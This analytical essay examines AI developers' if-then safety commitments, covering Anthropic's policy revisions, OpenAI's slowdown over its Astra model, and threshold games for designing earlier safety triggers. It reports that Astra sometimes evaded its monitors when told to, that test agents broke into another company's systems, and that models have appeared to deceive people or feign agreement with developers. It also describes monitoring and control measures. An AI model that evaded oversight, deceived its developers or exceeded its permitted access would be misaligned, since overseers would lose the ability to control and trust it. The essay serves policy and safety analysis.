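Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt on its own from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry.

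Part of the explanation is that the old promise was about to become much harder to keep. Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. By 2026 it thought that some of the measures it had in mind might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the missing levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

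Anthropic had also expected that if one of its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would help convince other developers and governments to act. But the test results were ambiguous, which made the case weak, and the company found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

Anthropic's main argument, in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one developer paused while the others continued with weak protections, the company argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

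This is the fear motive from the contribution game. The argument is strong, but outsiders cannot easily check whether fear was the motive. A company that simply wanted to keep building and selling models would also drop the promise, and could give the same reason.

One way to tell the two apart is to see what a company does once others have shown they are serious. Version 3.4 contains promises about this, mostly for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its work until it matches them. It will also delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar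 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of this obliges Anthropic to stop in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that originally worried it. The promise to match careful competitors resembles conditional cooperation, which fails when everyone waits for someone else to go first. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the evidence about its competitors was strong enough, and it warned that it would often lack the information to be sure.

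The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He is mostly right about safeguards. Anthropic describes what is in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Its promises about disclosure are firmer. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the private version and publish an assessment. These duties make dangers more visible but don't require the company to remove them.

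GovAI preferred that a company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it will not keep. Karnofsky's defence of the change is consistent with the escape clause he suggested in 2024. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, giving up the promise mainly removed a false assurance.

But a promise can affect a company's budget even if nobody is sure that the company would keep it. When Anthropic announced that it was abandoning the old structure, it said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements. The company built its ASL-3 protections while the promise to pause was in force, though nobody can say whether it would have built them as quickly without that promise.

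The rewrite made strategic delay easier to justify later. It was not itself a case of strategic delay, because Anthropic had not named any safeguard that it was postponing until its rivals moved.

### Dated goals instead of a threat

The new policy also requires Anthropic to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates. This addresses built-in delay more directly than the old policy did, because work on a dated goal starts whether or not a test has found anything. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goals that the company had completed, changed or withdrawn by October 2026.

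| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping customers' data for longer could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
| Launch ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Launched by April 2 |
| Complete the first phase of a study of extreme security practices | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then broadly completed |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed on time |
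| Check more systematically that models follow Anthropic's published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then withdrawn on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in the company's bug bounty combined | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic compared its automated jailbreak system with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

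The postponed goal concerned networks cut off from the outside world and similar measures, which take a long time to introduce. Anthropic postponed it ten days before it was due so that the people working on it could turn to more general security improvements, which the company expected to do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. These priorities were defensible, and nothing suggests that the company was waiting for its competitors.

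Anthropic's record of mostly punctual work is encouraging, but the company chose the goals, set the dates and decided whether it had succeeded. When it misses a target, it loses only reputation. The groups given intermediate targets in the laboratory experiments made none of these choices, and they lost money when they missed a target.

### A threshold that was hard to define

The most important trigger in the current policy is for AI that speeds up AI research. If models quickly improve their successors, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner than expected, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

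Anthropic introduced a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower of the two, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. As another precaution, it therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy would have required only above the threshold. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, with a new definition of the threshold.

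Anthropic concluded in its first assessment under the new policy that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an outside organization, replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic adjusted the definition again in April and July. Since July, the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and AI-driven research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective resources by nine, a doubled year would multiply them by 81.

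The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI systems doing research merely kept progress steady, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them, because a steady trend gives no reason to expect a runaway one. The company acknowledged that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practical terms.

The exact wording soon mattered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the required 2. Most of the researchers involved at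 both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of existing models. In the same series of filings, it admitted that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened.

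A trigger that responds to expectations is a sensible remedy for that problem, since a company can act on a forecast before the danger appears in its test results. But outsiders must trust the forecast, whereas the players in the contribution game could count the money in the account. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

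Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include the security projects and jailbreak search described above, and complete records of its AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic lists security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers only as a recommendation for the whole industry. When it made the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

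The announcement does make the promises about competitors relevant, so strategic delay could now occur. Anthropic may find that it has no clear lead and that not all of its rivals are careful, in which case those promises would not require it to wait. Its chief executive has meanwhile called for shared pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As of early December 2026, it is too soon to say whether Anthropic's response to this trigger will be timely.

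### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

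OpenAI prepared for the level below, "High", before it was certain that any model had reached it. It reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and strengthened the safeguards with each later launch.

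The more serious trigger came in the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week training pause and a longer hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

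On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold on August 18.

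The two-week pause, often the most quoted part of the episode, is weak evidence about the trigger. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Shortly before the Astra finding, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as a response to that incident. OpenAI's earlier account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), had given both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's security work might have been much the same without an if-then commitment.

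As part of its new safeguards, OpenAI separated risky training tasks from the internet and from its other systems, and began monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the task unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For the release, it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities and trained Astra to refuse more attempts at misuse. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

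OpenAI judged these measures sufficient, but its *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning, and its safeguards were in place before the public had access. It acted while it was still unsure whether the model had the capability, more than three weeks before confirming that it did. It quoted the same threshold in September as in August.

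The record inside the company is less clear-cut. Astra already had its abilities when OpenAI tested them, and some of the work with it was running under controls that the company then considered too weak, which is an example of built-in delay. OpenAI stopped the work until the controls were strong enough, so from then on the delay held up the company's work instead of leaving the risk in place. It is not known how long Astra had been capable of such attacks before the tests.

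OpenAI slowed down publicly and without asking its competitors to do the same, so there is no sign of strategic delay. But adding a safeguard that takes a few weeks is an easy test of a commitment, so the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if the missing safeguard took a year.

### Triggers from the past

Judging companies by their current thresholds may be too generous, because the people who set them have grown used to current models. One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment, under which a company would adopt whatever safeguards it would have promised if it had written its commitments several years ago.

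Someone drafting such a commitment in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or feign agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. Nobody is sure which safeguards would be appropriate, so by this argument companies should pause until safety researchers agree on some and the companies have put them in place. It also doesn't matter, on this view, whether a model strictly met each condition, because companies should stop once a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

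A series of small revisions can add up to a large retreat even if each looks reasonable next to the previous version. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026.

However, the 2020 commitment is imaginary, and anyone writing it today can easily pick conditions they know have since been met. Triggers that companies wrote down at the time are better evidence, and at least one supports the complaint. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this trigger into a checkpoint, which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically raise the safety standard.

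Anthropic said it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. This is the standard reply to retroactive commitments, that early thresholds are guesses and a developer should correct them as it learns more. A company that could never correct its thresholds would waste effort on harmless abilities and might overlook dangerous ones. Anthropic has also added triggers that were missing in 2023, including the one for automated research and another for helping state weapons programmes.

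The reply is correct but incomplete, because a company that crosses a threshold also learns how inconvenient the threshold is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expected the developer to move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to act on an obviously risky model that was technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, and that seems the better rule for a promise meant mainly to bind the company later.

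The timing of a revision is some evidence of whether a company is learning or making excuses. A revision is more credible if it comes long before any model is near the threshold. By this standard, Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is a mixed case, because it came before any rival had forced the choice but only two weeks after the company admitted that it was struggling to rule out that one of its own triggers had been met.

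## How far the laboratory game resembles AI development

Anyone who expects AI developers to behave like players in the contribution game is relying on an argument with five steps:

1. Safeguards are costly contributions to a good that everyone shares.
2. Disaster is likely if the developers' joint effort stays below a certain level.
3. Developers can see how much effort the others are making.
4. They can postpone their own effort.
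5. They will therefore act late, and may fall just short.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument by having AI developers, or people playing their part, pay in instalments towards a threshold. The closest work is LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which simulates a threshold game in which AI researchers either follow ethical norms or ignore them. Researchers who follow the norms give up part of their resources, and if too few members of a group do so, everyone in it may lose some or all of what they have. Cooperation did best in small groups, when researchers had to give up little and perceived a high risk. Few companies develop frontier AI, which should favour cooperation, but safeguards are expensive. The simulated researchers do not contribute over several rounds, so the model cannot show whether they would delay. LaCroix and Mohseni also doubt that conclusions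 about other dilemmas, such as climate change, transfer wholesale to AI.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also applies the collective-risk game to AI, but with language models as the players. Its evidence is about how those models play, which may have little to do with how the companies that build them behave.

### What a review of climate games found

Climate researchers have the same problem of getting from a game to the world. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies for Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI). Threshold games were the most common type, with 67 studies. The review lists seven ways in which economic games usually differ from real climate action:

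- Players start with no history of cooperation and no communication.
- The outcomes are abstract or symbolic.
- Success brings players private earnings, not a true public good.
- Players cooperate by giving money or taking less from a pot, not by refraining from something harmful.
- They choose openly between private and public gain, whereas real emissions are a side effect of other decisions.
- Disaster depends on a sharp threshold.
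- Everyone contributes in the same way.

Some of these differences matter less for AI. Martin and colleagues think threshold games fit treaty negotiations well and individuals' everyday choices poorly. A handful of AI companies that watch one another closely are more like governments negotiating a treaty than like millions of individual drivers.

Holding back a model is a bigger problem for the comparison. Money spent on a misuse filter resembles a payment into the game's shared account, but a lab that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that face a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 53.6%. If the labs instead agreed on the pace of research that was best for them jointly,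 it would fall to 4.1%. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that the most valuable contribution may be slower research rather than a payment.

The review also covers experiments that changed the standard game. In one, people gave less and free rode more when they had to contribute effort instead of money. Another found tentative evidence that groups have more trouble reaching a threshold when members can also take from the pot. If these results carry over to AI development, the standard game makes cooperation between developers look easier than it is.

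Two other studies in the review compared people's choices in a game with their donations towards carbon credits, and found that the choices may be poor predictors of the donations. Generalising from students in a laboratory to companies with boards, investors and lawyers is a bigger step. The effect of changing a rule may generalise to companies better than the amount people pay, but that is also an assumption.

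### What a company gets back from its own safeguards

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies this idea to AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society gets the benefit. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies are also tempted to free ride, because each gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for such improvements itself.

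Safeguards also protect the company that pays for them, because they can prevent embarrassing incidents and reassure business customers. In the standard game, by contrast, players get nothing back from a payment unless the group succeeds.

Suppose each euro a player pays brings a private benefit that they keep even if the group fails. At 90% risk, a euro held back in a failing group is worth only 10 cents on average, so any private benefit above 10 cents makes paying worthwhile even if the others don't pay. Players then no longer need to fear wasting their money, but they may still hold back in the hope that others will pay, because a euro held back in a successful group is worth a full euro.

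In AI development, unlike in the standard game, private benefits also reward early action, since a company that installs a filter a year sooner has fewer incidents for an extra year. Both effects make delay less likely than in the laboratory.

How much a developer benefits from its own safeguards depends on the safeguard. A company's good reputation may be worth little after a catastrophe, and its competitors get some of the benefit anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance might raise AI companies' profits by helping them avoid an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Without such a rule, it argues, developers would take too little care, because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and most of the losses would fall on others. Private benefits are probably strongest for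 filters against everyday misuse and weakest for expensive protection against rare disasters. Developers usually postpone the expensive protection until a trigger is reached.

### Getting ahead of the others

A player in the standard game who keeps €4 more than the others gets no further advantage from being ahead, whereas an AI company with a better model may win customers, investors and staff from its rivals.

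In *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) added competition among group members. They ran 48 groups of six over ten rounds. In half the groups, every player kept 50% of their remaining money if the group missed the target. In the other half, the two players with the most money left kept 90%, the middle two kept 50% and the two with the least kept 10%.

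Eighteen of the 24 groups without competition reached the target, compared with 12 of the 24 groups with competition. A difference this large would arise by chance about 13.5% of the time. Some groups without competition reached the target as early as round seven, while none with competition did so before round nine, though this difference may also be due to chance.

The experiment is an imperfect model of a race between companies. Its competition rule made failing together more profitable than succeeding together. Players who tied received the higher percentage, so everyone kept 90% of their money if nobody paid anything, but only 50% if they shared the cost equally and succeeded. Still, only six of the 144 players in the competitive groups never paid anything. Rank in the game also mattered only after a failure, whereas an AI company profits from its lead as long as disaster does not strike.

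In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies in a race. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

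These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, players who both always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an expected score of about 99 points.

People often chose Unsafe, even at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in a planned comparison of the 60% and 90% versions. In analyses not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

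If this pattern is real, carelessness in the race spread from one player to the other. In the standard game, one player's low contribution can instead lead another to contribute more, because someone can still make up the shortfall. However, the setback in the race hit only the winner, so the players were gambling with their own points rather than risking a shared disaster.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and extended it to up to five companies. The models followed such different patterns that the results show little about races in general.

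In Gan's model, labs compete while sharing a risk of disaster. Racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The rest comes from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. Competition's share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research and set the strength of competition to match, so the model shows what strong competition would do but not how strong competition actually is.

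Competition makes delay more likely than in the laboratory, though a race is not inevitable. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate, and any disaster ends both their profits. If the danger is low enough, they always race. If it is high enough, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, much as full payment and no payment both are in the contribution game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

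### When one careless developer is enough

In the standard game, only the total contribution matters, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that many shared goods work differently. He described a weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides, and a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts.

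Suppose six developers need either €120 in total or at least €20 from each.

| What the developers pay | Total | €120 needed in total | €20 needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pay €20 | €120 | Safe | Safe |
| Five pay €22, one pays €10 | €120 | Safe | Not safe |
| Five pay €40, one pays nothing | €200 | Safe | Not safe |

If each of the six independently has a 95% chance of doing its part, all six will do so only about 74% of the time. A group that could tolerate one failure would be safe about 97% of the time.

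Companies' efforts probably combine differently for different safeguards. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one, so protection against theft depends largely on the company with the weakest security. A published safety technique is closer to a best-shot good, because one discovery can protect everyone who adopts it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project, listed another type called mutual restraint, with nuclear non-proliferation as its example. An agreement to slow AI development would be of this type.

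Gan's labs fall between the total and weakest-link rules, because a catastrophe at any lab harms them all but each lab's care still lowers the risk. If the three labs contribute equally to a 75% risk and one becomes perfectly safe while the others change nothing, the risk falls only to about 60%. If two become perfectly safe, it is still about 37%. This calculation has no sharp threshold, so a little more effort always lowers the risk a little, as in the version of the laboratory game where risk falls gradually.

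Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can cover for anyone else, so a company gains nothing by waiting for others to contribute its share. But the fear of contributing for nothing becomes a stronger reason to delay, because one careless company can make everyone else's effort useless. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their players moved in turn, so later players could see what others had done before risking their own money.

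That result is encouraging for developers only if they can see one another's efforts. Otherwise, careful companies may delay expensive security measures until they trust the least careful one. With published research, developers are tempted to wait for someone else to make the discovery.

### What developers can see of one another

Players in the standard game usually see every payment. AI companies publish policies and risk reports, but rivals cannot easily tell how much effort a safeguard took or whether it works. Companies also have reasons to keep the details secret, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

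Fudenberg and Koh extended their model to cases where companies see a rival's new AI system only when it goes into use. A longer delay before a rival sees the system gives a company more time to speed up secretly and build a lead before the rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough.

In a laboratory experiment by Kumar and Dutt, which Mokos and colleagues cite, groups were significantly less likely to succeed when players could not see what others had contributed. Companies willing to act if others do should therefore be more likely to delay when they cannot see what others are doing. Poor visibility also prevents a company that hopes to free ride from judging whether the others are doing enough without it.

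An outside auditor could restore some of this visibility. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal for several companies to appoint the same auditor to test all their frontier models. Each company would promise to pause certain work if one of its models failed the auditor's tests. Competition law complicates such plans, since rivals who agree to pause are also agreeing to restrict output. It would not stop companies from pausing if a law required them to.

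The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, introduced safety audits but did not limit the speed of AI development. Gan expects labs to keep racing as fast as before, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Seeing what a rival is doing helps only if someone can respond to it.

### Lead times and the missing last round

In the laboratory game, money reaches the group account as soon as a player pays it, but an AI safeguard may take months or years to build, and the research behind it may fail. If payments in the standard game took three rounds to arrive, a group with an empty account would pass the point of no return after round two instead of round five.

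When a safeguard takes a long time to build, starting late is more dangerous, but it is unclear whether developers become more likely to start late. A developer that knows a safeguard will take two years has a good reason to begin now. If the technology is improving, it also has a reason to wait, because the safeguard may be cheaper to build next year or a competitor may publish a solution.

Early safety research can have a lasting benefit, unlike an early payment in the standard game. In Gan's model, each month of research at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. Simulated players in the contribution game paid sooner when they could earn enough interest on early payments. Companies might likewise start research sooner if they kept its full benefit, but much of that benefit would go to their rivals.

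AI development also has no announced final round. In the laboratory, an uncertain end led players to pay earlier, but unlike AI developers, they knew the odds and had a guaranteed minimum number of rounds.

This difference should make delay less likely if companies mainly fear a disaster for which they are unprepared. Competition could reverse the effect. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players didn't know when the game would end, so a player who fell behind might have no time to catch up, which is a reason to take risks early. Without a known deadline, companies also lack a signal for the kind of joint last effort that rescued some laboratory groups that had started late.

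### Responding to a test instead of to other players

Players in the contribution game respond to one another's payments, whereas an if-then commitment ties a developer's actions to its own test results. If the developer keeps the commitment, strategic delay matters less than it does in the laboratory game.

But an if-then commitment makes built-in delay more likely. A player under a similar rule would contribute nothing until a warning appeared, then contribute as fast as possible. That works only if the warning comes early enough for the group to reach the threshold, which some of the halfway warnings in the experiments did not.

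Companies also reach the trigger at different times. Every player in the standard game can pay in round one, while the company with the most capable model will usually meet its trigger first. It must then honor its commitment while its rivals are still free to continue, just when its lead is most valuable. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced too, but that is enough to make a purely self-interested company race.

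### Late, but just short?

Even if all the other steps were true, developers would not necessarily act late. Some laboratory groups paid early or evenly under the same payoffs that led others to delay. Competition and poor visibility make delay by AI companies more likely than the standard game suggests, while private benefits make it less likely. Nobody has measured these effects on a common scale, so their net effect cannot be reliably estimated.

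The prediction of a narrow miss is even weaker. Groups in the 2008 experiment could miss narrowly because they knew the target and most of their members were trying to reach it. Developers have no agreed total to aim for, and when laboratory groups did not know the threshold, their contributions varied widely. Under a weakest-link rule, one company could leave everyone unprotected even if the total were far more than enough.

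## Designing earlier and graduated triggers

The laboratory results don't establish whether AI developers will wait for one another. Built-in delay is easier to predict, and a developer can allow for it by setting the trigger far enough below the dangerous level.

### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a developer can score its models on a single scale of dangerous capability. The buffer it needs depends on how fast the scores are rising, how often it tests, how long the safeguard takes to build and how far a test might underestimate a model:

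buffer = growth per month × (months between tests + months of lead time) + measurement error

The trigger has to be early enough to cover the worst case. A model may score just below the trigger on one test, so nobody acts until the next. The developer then starts building the safeguard, and its models keep improving until the safeguard is ready. The trigger also has to allow for measurement error, because the model may have been more capable than its score indicated.

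In a hypothetical example, models become dangerous at 100 points and improve by 2 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs six months to build the safeguard, and its tests may be off by up to 4 points. The buffer is 2 × (3 + 6) + 4 = 22 points, so the developer should set the trigger at 78 points.

A model that scores just under 78 could really be at 82. Three months later it is at 88, and its score of 84 sets off the trigger. The developer starts work, and the safeguard is ready six months later, just as the model reaches 100.

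| Change to the example | Buffer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 78 |
| Growth doubles to 4 points a month | 40 | 60 |
| Preparation cuts the lead time to two months | 14 | 86 |
| Both of these | 24 | 76 |
| The developer tests every month | 18 | 82 |
| The measurement error rises to 10 points | 28 | 72 |
| The developer stops improving its models at the trigger | 10 | 90 |

If growth doubles and the developer leaves the trigger at 78, the model can reach 100 six weeks after crossing the trigger, four and a half months before the safeguard is ready. Such a change is plausible, since METR calculated in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In this example, preparing in advance offsets nearly all of the effect of the doubling.

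Growth that accelerates during the wait is harder to allow for. If models gain 2 points in the first month and each month's gain is 10% larger than the last, they gain about 27 points in nine months instead of 18. The trigger would then have to be set at about 69.

The last row of the table shows how much a promise to pause reduces the buffer a developer needs. If development stops at the trigger, the lead time no longer matters, and the buffer only has to cover measurement error and the gap between tests. Anthropic's original policy relied on such a promise. In the worst case, its buffer left a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, which would last about ten weeks if effective compute grew ninefold a year and about five weeks at double that pace. Anthropic has since dropped both the buffer and the promise. Without a pause, a developer needs either a larger buffer or safeguards that are ready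 in advance.

The formula is useful for deciding what a developer should estimate and publish, even though real capabilities do not fit on one scale and nobody knows exactly where danger begins. Outsiders cannot judge whether a trigger is early enough unless they know how long the safeguard it calls for takes to put in place.

### The cost of acting too soon

A buffer designed for the worst case is usually larger than necessary. Suppose test errors average out to zero and a model is equally likely to pass 78 points at any time between two tests. On average, the safeguard will be ready when the model is at 93 points, three and a half months before the model becomes dangerous. During those months, a filter may block legitimate requests without preventing any harm.

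A developer can weigh the risk of having a safeguard ready too late against that of having it ready too early. Suppose danger is equally likely to begin anywhere from 90 to 110 points, and being a month late is k times as bad as being a month early. The developer then minimizes the expected loss by accepting a 1/(k + 1) chance of being late. If k is 19, that chance is 5%, so the safeguard should be ready by 91 points. With the same 22-point buffer, the trigger should be at 69. If being late and being early are equally bad, it should be at 78.

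People who disagree about early triggers often disagree about k. Early triggers also burden some companies much more than others. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described AI companies that had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter, METR's policy director, that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team to security.

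Work that starts too early may also achieve little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would therefore have learned little about controlling such behaviour. This is a fair objection to starting some alignment research early, but it hardly applies to ordinary computer security, because a company did not need a deceptive model to start protecting its servers.

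### Buffers in existing frameworks

Google DeepMind built a buffer into its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version includes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, the company can test more often or move the threshold. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards, which is the purpose of a buffer. However, an alert threshold based on the next test covers the gap between tests but may not cover the lead time.

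Anthropic and OpenAI have relied more on uncertainty as a trigger, and both have strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous capability. This deals with measurement error, since the company acts as if the model has the capability. But it may not leave enough time to build a safeguard from scratch, because there is no buffer left once a model might already be dangerous.

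The measurement error is probably growing. In 2025, Painter described an experiment in which METR gave AI models research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. In early versions, the models did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected models to master even tasks of this length soon, after which a model's failure on them would no longer be evidence that it was safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since written in *An Alien Mind* that it is increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable AI is.

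Extreme security is the hardest safeguard to put into an if-then commitment. Many companies borrow their security levels from RAND. The third level is meant to stop non-state hacking groups, and the higher ones are meant to stop states. Painter noted that experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state, or for how long. If it cannot, a promise to reach a level that keeps states out before continuing amounts to a promise to stop indefinitely, and the company would have a strong reason to abandon that promise as the trigger approached.

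Painter still thought such commitments helped. They turned security from a side project into something that could one day delay the company's main product, so companies hired more people for it. But Painter wanted clearer terms for the escape clause in METR's original proposal, which let a company carry on in an emergency if it warned the authorities and called for government action. Painter asked what would count as calling for action, and whether the company should have to tell the public exactly why the risk was so high. Without answers, a company could use the exception whenever a rival seemed to be catching up.

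### Four ways to start sooner

Each of the designs below changes a different part of the buffer calculation.

| Design | What it changes | Delay it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier trigger | Makes the buffer larger | Built-in delay |
| Graduated triggers | Give each safeguard a buffer that fits its lead time | Built-in delay and, if rivals take part, some strategic delay |
| Preparation by fixed dates | Shortens the lead time that remains at the trigger | Built-in delay |
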